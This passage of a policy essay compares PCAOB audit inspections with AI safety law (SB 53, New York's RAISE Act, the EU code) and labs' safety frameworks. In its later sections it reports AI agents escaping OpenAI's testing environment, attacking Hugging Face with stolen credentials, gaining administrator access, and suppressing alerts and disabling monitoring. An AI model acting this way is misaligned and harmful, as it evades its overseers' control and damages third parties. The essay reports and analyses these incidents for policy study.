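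The main rival explanation is that other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, such as the checks on internal controls, reassured investors. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from those checks, and it was not concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors after Enron. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, so readers may want other evidence. The study also measures what investors believed, and inspections that achieved little could still have reassured them.

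### How all these findings can be true

The studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Suppose inspections cut the share of careless audits from 20% to 10% at every accounting firm. Investors then have good reason to trust all published accounts more, as Gipper and colleagues found. But a company choosing between two firms learns nothing useful, because both improved equally and neither firm's inspection report includes a grade, which is consistent with Lennox and Pittman's results. A regulator can therefore make a whole industry more reliable while giving the public less help in comparing its members.

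The disagreement over peer review is harder to settle. Clients may have reacted to opinions that were a poor guide to the accuracy of accounts, or the reviews may have detected overworked staff and poor supervision, which do not always lead to visible errors. Unfavourable opinions were also so rare that a statistical test could easily miss a real connection between them and errors in accounts. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, reviewed the research on both systems and found that outside checks of either kind are associated with better audits, although findings often conflict. The strongest criticism of peer review is therefore that reviewers seldom failed a firm, rather than that they could not recognise a bad one.

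### The profession's rules outlived its inspectors

The profession's rules changed more slowly than its inspectors. In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing auditing standards, as OSHA had done with the hygienists' chemical limits. It called the standards "interim" but set no date for them to lapse, and two decades later many were still in force with few changes. The standard on how auditors confirm a client's balances with banks and customers dated largely from the early 1990s, and the PCAOB did not replace it until 2023.

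The PCAOB could revise its standards much more easily than OSHA could, since it needed only the SEC's approval after public comment. Its slowness was therefore due more to priorities than to legal obstacles. The board must inspect firms on a fixed timetable, which takes up most of its staff, but nothing forced it to update a standard in any particular year.

The PCAOB's standard on quality control shows how long a replacement can take. The board adopted it in May 2024 and the SEC approved it that September, but by June 2026 it had still not taken effect, and the PCAOB was considering whether it imposed unnecessary costs. Thomson Reuters reports in *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* that board member Kara Stein, in a debate on the budget, still named modernising "decades old audit standards" among the board's achievements.

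Outdated standards did less damage in auditing than in workplace safety because audit inspectors could ask for better work without a new rule. The 2010 instruction on internal controls changed what auditors did within a few years. When a chemical has a numerical limit, a safety inspector cannot demand more, since an employer who meets an outdated limit has complied.

### Altered files and leaked lists

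An accounting firm that wanted a good result could choose a friendly reviewer under peer review, but under the PCAOB it has to influence what the inspectors see. Inspectors examine only a few dozen of a large firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and the firm learns which ones when the inspectors request the files. A firm that finds out earlier can specially prepare those audits for inspection.

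KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, illicitly learned which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. Its audits had done badly in earlier inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought along confidential inspection plans. People still working at the PCAOB later leaked lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG partners used the lists to review those audits again and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG dismissed several partners in 2017, including the head of its audit practice. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered cheating by staff on training exams.

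Milder forms of gaming seem to be fairly common. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors from public regulators in 20 countries. Only 8% said auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, and another 48% said it was rare. A third said auditors never improperly obtain advance information about inspections. Inspections did less to improve audit quality in countries whose inspectors thought such leaks happened, as one would expect if leaks let firms prepare only the files that inspectors will read.

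Most of the inspectors still believed that their work changed auditing. About 86% said that auditors frequently responded by documenting more, and 64% said that they frequently did more testing. The gap suggests that some of the response is paperwork. But 39% had frequently seen firms take weaker partners off public-company audits, which is a bigger change for a firm than adding documentation. The inspectors may have overrated their own usefulness, but countries where inspectors reported more testing also had larger improvements in a separate measure of audit quality.

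Inspectors most often attributed auditors' cooperation to concern about publicity. Four in five agreed that auditors act to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% mentioned the risk of fines. In most of the countries, however, the law forbids the regulator from publishing findings about a named firm.

### The fall in deficiency rates

Firms most want to keep down their deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with too little evidence. The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market, rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It stayed at 26% in 2023 and then fell quickly.

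The table uses figures from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The years are inspection years.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

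Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, so EY's 5% deficiency rate represents three audits, down from 18 a year earlier.

The SEC remade the PCAOB between the 2025 inspections and the publication of the Big Four's results in August 2026. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million for the year, a cut of 9.4%, and reduced pay by 52% for the chair and 42% for the other board members (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), Atkins called the cut an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission. A new chairman, the former EY partner Demetrios Logothetis, took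 office in February, and only one member of the old board stayed.

### The case that the inspector weakened

In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the 2025 figures. If the Big Four's deficiency rate had kept falling as it did between 2023 and 2024, it would have reached 14%, not 8%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop at about 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for EY's. Those odds make luck in drawing the sample very unlikely, but they don't show whether the audits changed, the inspectors changed, or the PCAOB picked easier audits to inspect.

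Kramer also finds the dates of the reports suspicious. In 2025 the board dated all four reports the same day, but in 2026 it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report before the board finishes it, and can then appeal to the SEC. The staggered dates would make sense if PwC and EY had persuaded the board to remove some findings. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspectors' findings.

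Kramer thinks an appeal to the SEC is the less likely route, because the PCAOB normally publishes a partly redacted report while an appeal is pending, and none appeared. Appeals can work, however, and in 2026 the PCAOB revised a different inspection report after the SEC ruled on it. Both the PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY, the firm with the largest improvement, and neither body has said whether the two officials recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

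Enforcement fell at the same time. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before Williams left in July and five in the rest of the year. More than 98% of the $17.6 million in penalties came under Williams. A departing chair may hurry to finish cases, so the contrast probably exaggerates the change in policy. Weaker deterrence from fewer penalties could not have improved the 2025 results, but it could make later audits worse.

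### The case that audits improved

The timing counts against the simplest version of Kramer's suspicion. Inspectors in 2025 mostly examined audits of companies' 2024 accounts, which the firms had largely finished before Williams resigned. In September 2025, months before the new members arrived, the acting chair, George Botic, said early results showed lower rates. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* makes the same point in response to readers who suspect the new appointees altered the figures. But the new board approved the final reports, so it could have removed findings inspectors had made under the old one.

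The firms had also begun to improve while Williams was still in charge and criticising them publicly. EY, whose rate had reached 46% in 2022, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The investment could plausibly explain some of the improvement, but EY has an interest in that explanation, and its spending does not explain Deloitte's equally low rate. Low rates are also not new, since Deloitte's was 4% in 2020.

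Improvement also extended beyond the Big Four. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the rate across all 780 inspected audits fell from 38% to 23%. Among American firms outside the international networks, it fell from 52% to 18% for those the PCAOB inspects every year and from 53% to 32% for the smaller ones. If the board had protected only its most powerful firms, the others should not have improved so much. A general relaxation would explain these figures better, but then the rate should also have fallen for foreign members of the large networks, where it rose slightly, from 24% to 26%.

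American results also differ from those of other regulators. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a 2025 survey by the international forum of audit regulators, answered by 52 jurisdictions, found more problems than the year before. The American fall in problems was therefore not part of a worldwide improvement, and it could reflect real progress by American firms or softer treatment of them.

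Audits probably did improve between 2023 and 2025, because the fall began under a demanding chair and appeared early in the 2025 inspections. It is uncertain how much of the last drop, from 20% to 8%, was real. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working out the causes.

### Evidence that could settle it

The draft reports would be the most direct evidence. If inspectors originally found 14% of the Big Four's audits deficient and the board cut that to 8%, the board's judgment explains much of the fall in the reported rate. The law keeps the drafts secret, but the firms may show them to the audit committees of the companies they audit, and Kramer urges those committees to ask for them. Congress could probably ask for them too. Even with the drafts, someone would have to read the disputed files, because a removed finding might have been a mistake by the staff.

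The PCAOB could also separate the audits it picked at random from those it picked as risky. A fall in deficiencies among the random ones could not come from choosing easier targets. A better test would be to have inspectors review a sample of files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the year or the firm. If they found the 2025 files much better, the improvement would be real.

Later corrections to companies' accounts would be slower evidence. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, the big firms' advocacy group, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction. The group uses this to argue that a deficiency seldom means the accounts were wrong. At that rate, corrections among inspected audits are also too rare to show a year-to-year change, so researchers would need to count them across the whole stock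 market for several years. They could also repeat Gipper and colleagues' test in reverse and check whether share prices have begun to respond less to profit announcements.

### A regulator that depends on its own supervisor

The 2025 figures are hard to interpret because the SEC controls who sits on the PCAOB's board. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the SEC must be free to remove board members without showing misconduct. The SEC replaced the whole board around the beginning of 2018, removed its chairman in 2021 and replaced most of the board in 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped the provision.

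The deficiency rate may reflect these changes as well as audit quality. It rose from 16% to 26% in 2022, the first year of Williams's term, and fell to 8% in results approved by the next board. Pandemic disruption to audits around 2021 is another possible cause of the rise. But the rate always depends partly on how strict inspectors are, and outsiders can't easily tell a change in strictness from a change in audit quality.

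Peer review had a similar weakness, since the accountants' institute could cut off the Public Oversight Board's money when the board became troublesome. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved that power from the profession to the SEC. Auditors can no longer choose their inspectors, but the strength of the new inspector, the PCAOB, now depends on what each administration wants from it.

The PCAOB is rethinking how it inspects. In May 2026 it set up a council of outsiders to advise on inspections, and by August it had given the council proposals to rely more on each firm's own quality control and to change what inspection reports contain. Relying on quality control could let inspectors deal with the causes of bad audits instead of individual files. It would also make later deficiency rates hard to compare with those of 2025, and so make it harder to tell whether that year's audits were as good as they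 looked.

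## How AI labs' safety frameworks have been written into law

SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is management-based regulation, like the meat rule of 1996, but no inspector visits the labs and no agency approves their frameworks. If a lab breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can sue. Congress went further with auditors, creating a public inspector with full-time staff and access to their files.

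Legislators had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as AI developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute, recounts that Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended transparency and testing by outsiders. In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they dropped the requirement from the final version. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

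### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

At least one model had probably passed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations by the time Newsom signed the bill, although some commentators claimed that none had, which would have left the law with nobody to regulate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A large lab can easily cross the threshold. One of the Nvidia chips common in AI data centres at the time could perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training used a third of that capacity, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach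 10^26 operations in about 35 days. Labs rarely publish their totals, so outsiders often can't tell which of a lab's smaller models the law covers.

A framework must describe how the lab tests for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the lab's use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, the risk that a model used internally will get around the lab's controls, and the protection of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

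The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

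Each lab decides how demanding its framework should be. In August 2025 xAI published a policy under which it could accept a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. California's SB 53 would not force xAI to choose a stricter figure.

SB 53 requires labs to follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises legally binding. If a lab promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, it breaks the law by releasing a model it has tested only in-house. A rival that never made the promise can lawfully release an identical model after the same in-house tests. This gives labs a reason to promise less, as the prospect of audits did for the platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code.

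A lab can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore drop a safeguard and release the model that safeguard was meant to cover before the public learned of the change. The Act leaves unclear whether the old version binds the lab until the new one is published, though a court could decide that it does. A lab can rewrite its framework in a month without anyone's permission, whereas OSHA's chemical limits became outdated because they were so hard to change.

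California law requires a large AI lab to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and to state how far outsiders took part in them. The lab must also regularly send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

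Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers only four kinds of incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from an actual catastrophe also counts. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

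The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large labs to give them an anonymous internal channel. These measures may matter more than the fines, because outsiders can rarely see whether a lab followed its framework.

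### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all nine call for developers to write a framework, assess risks, apply safeguards and publish at least part of the framework. They differ mainly in which models and harms they cover, and in whether anyone outside the company has to check its work.

| Regime | Status | Outside assessment |
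|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Optional, but the lab must disclose whether it used any |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional, but the lab must disclose whether it used any |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 | Expected of signatories for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

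New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The Act's first version required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after companies and others opposed it. CSIS notes that the Act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most similar laws. Illinois went further than either state by requiring outside audits. Michigan's bill would also require them, but it was far from passing in June 2026.

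Under the California and New York laws, a regulator that suspects a lab of breaking its framework depends largely on the lab's publications, employee disclosures and subpoenas. Illinois law requires an audit, so an auditor working for the lab can look for breaches by comparing the framework with the lab's internal records. The experience of hospitals and bond issuers suggests that the value of such audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

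The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than California's. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold, and it can designate smaller models too. Developers must consider threats such as large-scale manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives signatories an accepted way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, as platforms do if they decline the disinformation code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

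The code also sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by its model. A breach can therefore be reportable under the EU code even if nobody is hurt, which is usually not the case under California law. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the code covers accidents with experimental models.

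Until August 2026 the European Commission could offer guidance on these duties but could not punish a company for breaking them. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, a much stronger threat than California's.

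The American state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override them. A federal law could therefore replace the state laws before anyone can measure their effects.

### Anthropic's two documents

SB 53 came into force after the leading labs had published their own frameworks, so each lab had to decide which of its promises to place under the law. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Act's requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary commitment that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

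Under its older policy, Anthropic promised that if it developed a model whose dangers it could not yet contain, it would stop training more powerful models until its safeguards caught up. It replaced that promise in February 2026. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them.

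Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it was hard to make a convincing public case for drastic action. Governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped. One company probably could not put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the most dangerous models, especially protection against theft by hostile states. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

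Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competitors have not stopped. A company that keeps such a promise only when it has nothing to lose gives the public little protection. Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without a clear threshold the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. The new reports partly address the criticism by giving outsiders more regular information than the old policy did, but they do not commit Anthropic to stopping.

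Anthropic's change is only weakly comparable to what happened with the EU's disinformation code. The platforms withdrew their promises before auditors could check them, but Anthropic dropped its promise eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had also already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so dropping the promise from its voluntary policy did little to reduce its exposure to the law. The company had endorsed the bill before it passed. Competition and the difficulty of building the safeguards would have given it the same reasons to change its policy without any law.

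SB 53 may have influenced how Anthropic divided its commitments. A lab that puts only what the law requires into its legal document can keep more ambitious promises in a voluntary one and drop them without having to justify the change under the Act. This protects labs that want to experiment with ambitious promises, but the law then enforces only the less ambitious ones. The separation is incomplete, because the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can also apply to a voluntary policy.

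### What the other labs changed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also revised their frameworks around the time of the law, but several of the most important changes came before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. These clauses resemble TikTok's condition that it would keep its fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same. They matter more now that these frameworks have legal force, because a lab that uses an exception in its own framework has arguably complied with it.

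Google DeepMind's next revision, in September 2025, was stricter. It added the risk that a model could be used to manipulate people on a large scale and gave more attention to models that might resist their operators' control. It appeared a week before Newsom signed SB 53, when the bill's contents were already public, but Google also had the EU code to consider, so the revision could be a response to either or to neither.

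Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its 2026 replacement also covers loss of control, which SB 53 lists among the catastrophic risks. xAI replaced its August policy with a Frontier AI Framework on 31 December 2025. The law probably explains the timing, since SB 53 took effect the next day.

SB 53 seems to have had the most effect on the text of frameworks that had gaps. It gave labs that already promised more than the legal minimum little reason to keep their extra commitments. A similar problem appeared in hospital accreditation, where tighter supervision made accreditors more consistent but weakened their reasons to exceed Medicare's standards. Labs also helped shape the minimum. CSIS points out that Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating the state bills, and that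 the proposal left out security measures found in every other scheme in the comparison.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 depended on a few words in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classed it as "High" for cybersecurity risk, a category for models that could remove obstacles to serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model in that category.

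OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both strong hacking skills and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It was confident that it had complied with the law. Critics objected that OpenAI could have clarified the text before releasing the model.

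The disagreement was about what OpenAI's own rule required. Most of the facts were undisputed, and OpenAI itself had placed the model in the high-risk category and explained which safeguards it had left out. Edelman described the same problem in employment law, where employers were the first to interpret a vague duty and judges later accepted their interpretation. An AI lab is in an even stronger position than those employers because it also writes the rule and can amend it.

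The attorney general could ask a court to adopt the ordinary meaning of the published text, whatever the lab says it intended. Such a ruling would give labs a reason to write more precisely, but it might also lead them to write precise rules that demand very little. A regulator could limit this by setting minimum content, as the meat rule did when it required each plant to set a limit at every critical control point. SB 53, however, mostly requires labs to describe their own approach.

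### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case began in July 2026 with a security failure during OpenAI's testing of experimental models. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of the testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

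In August OpenAI asked for a stronger law. OpenAI gave up little by asking, and a stronger law would also bind its competitors. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation, and at the end of that month his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

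California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It describes another attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

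The most informative figure in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The rest of the complaint consists of allegations that no court has yet tested. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

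### Why the state relied on older laws

Bonta did not sue under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports the same two grounds. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the claims more fully and includes none under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its models, acted unfairly by developing them without adequate safeguards, and created a danger to anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

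The narrow wording of SB 53 probably explains much of this. The attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have killed or injured anyone, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. It happened during testing, which could also exclude it from the category for models that deceive their developers. A later episode fits that category better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. To treat this as a critical safety incident, the state would still have to show that it revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

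A claim that OpenAI broke its published framework would raise different problems. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that would not necessarily breach SB 53, because the Act enforces the published framework and not every internal rule. The state would have to identify a sentence in the framework that OpenAI had broken, then win an argument about its wording like the one that followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

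The older laws also offer more useful remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, while under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, repay money and give up profits. SB 53 might bring in more money. For 80 incidents, a fine of $1 million each would come to $80 million, whereas the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 each would come to $200,000, or $400,000 if the court applied it to both OpenAI entities. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as one for each person misled, which could make the Unfair Competition Law total far higher.

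The Unfair Competition Law can also make a company liable for breaking another statute, so the state could in principle have used a breach of SB 53 to support its existing claim. Bonta left it out, which kept the case from depending on how a court first interprets a new law. This is sensible for the state, but it postpones a ruling on what SB 53 requires. SB 53 may still help the state indirectly, because a lab must now publish statements about its safeguards that a court can compare with its conduct.

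Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups can't sue under it. A few days before Bonta acted, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their models. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

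The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings help the public and investors understand the risks. If courts treat them as evidence of wrongdoing, lawyers will advise labs to say less. That would weaken SB 53, which depends on labs describing risks candidly.

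Eight other states brought related cases against OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida and Texas have sued too. Those suits mostly concern harm to people who use ChatGPT, and some ask courts to require outside checks before OpenAI develops or tests new models. Vinyas notes that California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. That theory fits the danger better, since people can't avoid a runaway agent by choosing not to use ChatGPT. A reply to the post predicted that California's case would move too slowly to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before trial.

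### Text, conduct and outcomes

SB 53 has made the formal rules stricter. Before 2026, a lab could have withdrawn its framework without breaking any law, and no state agency was entitled to a report on the risks of models the lab used only internally. The law does less to strengthen the contents of the frameworks, because each lab still chooses its own thresholds.

There is less evidence on labs' conduct, and it is less encouraging. OpenAI allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised, a month after the promise became binding. If OpenAI's account is right, its framework was too unclear for anyone to know what to expect. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of containment and monitoring at a lab that had published a framework and was subject to the law, though the law may have prevented other breaches. Nobody publishes a figure for how often AI labs follow their frameworks,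 equivalent to the deficiency rate for auditors.

OpenAI's 80 losses of control cannot show whether outcomes are improving either, because the figure comes with no count of test runs and there is no comparable figure from before the law. Suppose a lab records 40 losses of control in 2,000 test runs one year and 80 in 10,000 the next. The number has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2% to 0.8%. The public may still be in greater danger if the second year's models can do far more damage. The lab might also have found more cases because it improved its monitoring.

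Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect the evidence that later laws will need. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed, and that reports from the labs can ease this problem. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen the outside groups that test models. Several people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are independent of the organizations involved.

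The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027 and will not name the labs. Under the current definition of such an incident, the summary might leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

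## What the earlier transitions imply for the design of AI safety rules

SB 53 lets each lab write its own safety rules and leaves it to California's attorney general to find out whether the lab follows them. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further. The earlier transitions are useful evidence about the choices in those bills only where AI labs resemble the industries involved.

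### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for inspecting AI labs, because only a handful of companies build the most powerful models. One body could visit every lab regularly, as the operators' institute, INPO, visits every American nuclear plant. The regulator of English solicitors has too many firms to visit, so it is a poor model for AI. But INPO got much of its authority from the operators' shared liability for accidents. AI labs compete hard, and none of them has to pay for a rival's disaster, so an association of labs would have much weaker reasons to police its members.

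Legislators depend on the AI labs' knowledge as they once depended on doctors'. Workplace chemical limits are a poor precedent for this dependence, because most of the hygienists who wrote them worked for governments and universities. Auditing is a better precedent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) hired experienced auditors as its inspectors, and an AI regulator could likewise recruit from the labs if it could pay enough.

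The harms that AI laws aim to prevent are rare and extreme, as in nuclear power. Meat safety is a misleading comparison because inspectors can test a carcass for Salmonella at any time. Nuclear regulators could at least count automatic reactor shutdowns. AI regulators could similarly count a lab's losses of control during testing if every lab defined them the same way and reported how many tests it ran.

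Chemical exposure limits are also a poor model for AI danger thresholds. An air sample gives a number that is either above the limit or below it, whereas tests of an AI model can leave the level of risk unclear. Anthropic (2026), explaining the February revision of its safety policy, wrote that thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

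Auditing is a closer parallel, because inspectors and accounting firms often disagree over how much evidence is enough. METR had a similar disagreement with Anthropic over Anthropic's August 2026 report on AI that does AI research. After reading the private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

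### How far AI can move while a rule is pending

None of the older industries changed as fast as AI. Web privacy came closest, and the Federal Trade Commission kept a vague standard current there by bringing new cases. A two-year revision cycle like that of the engineers' boiler code would be far too slow for AI.

OSHA took more than seven years on average to finish a major standard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and a model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the limit would double about 23 times in seven years, while OSHA finished one standard.

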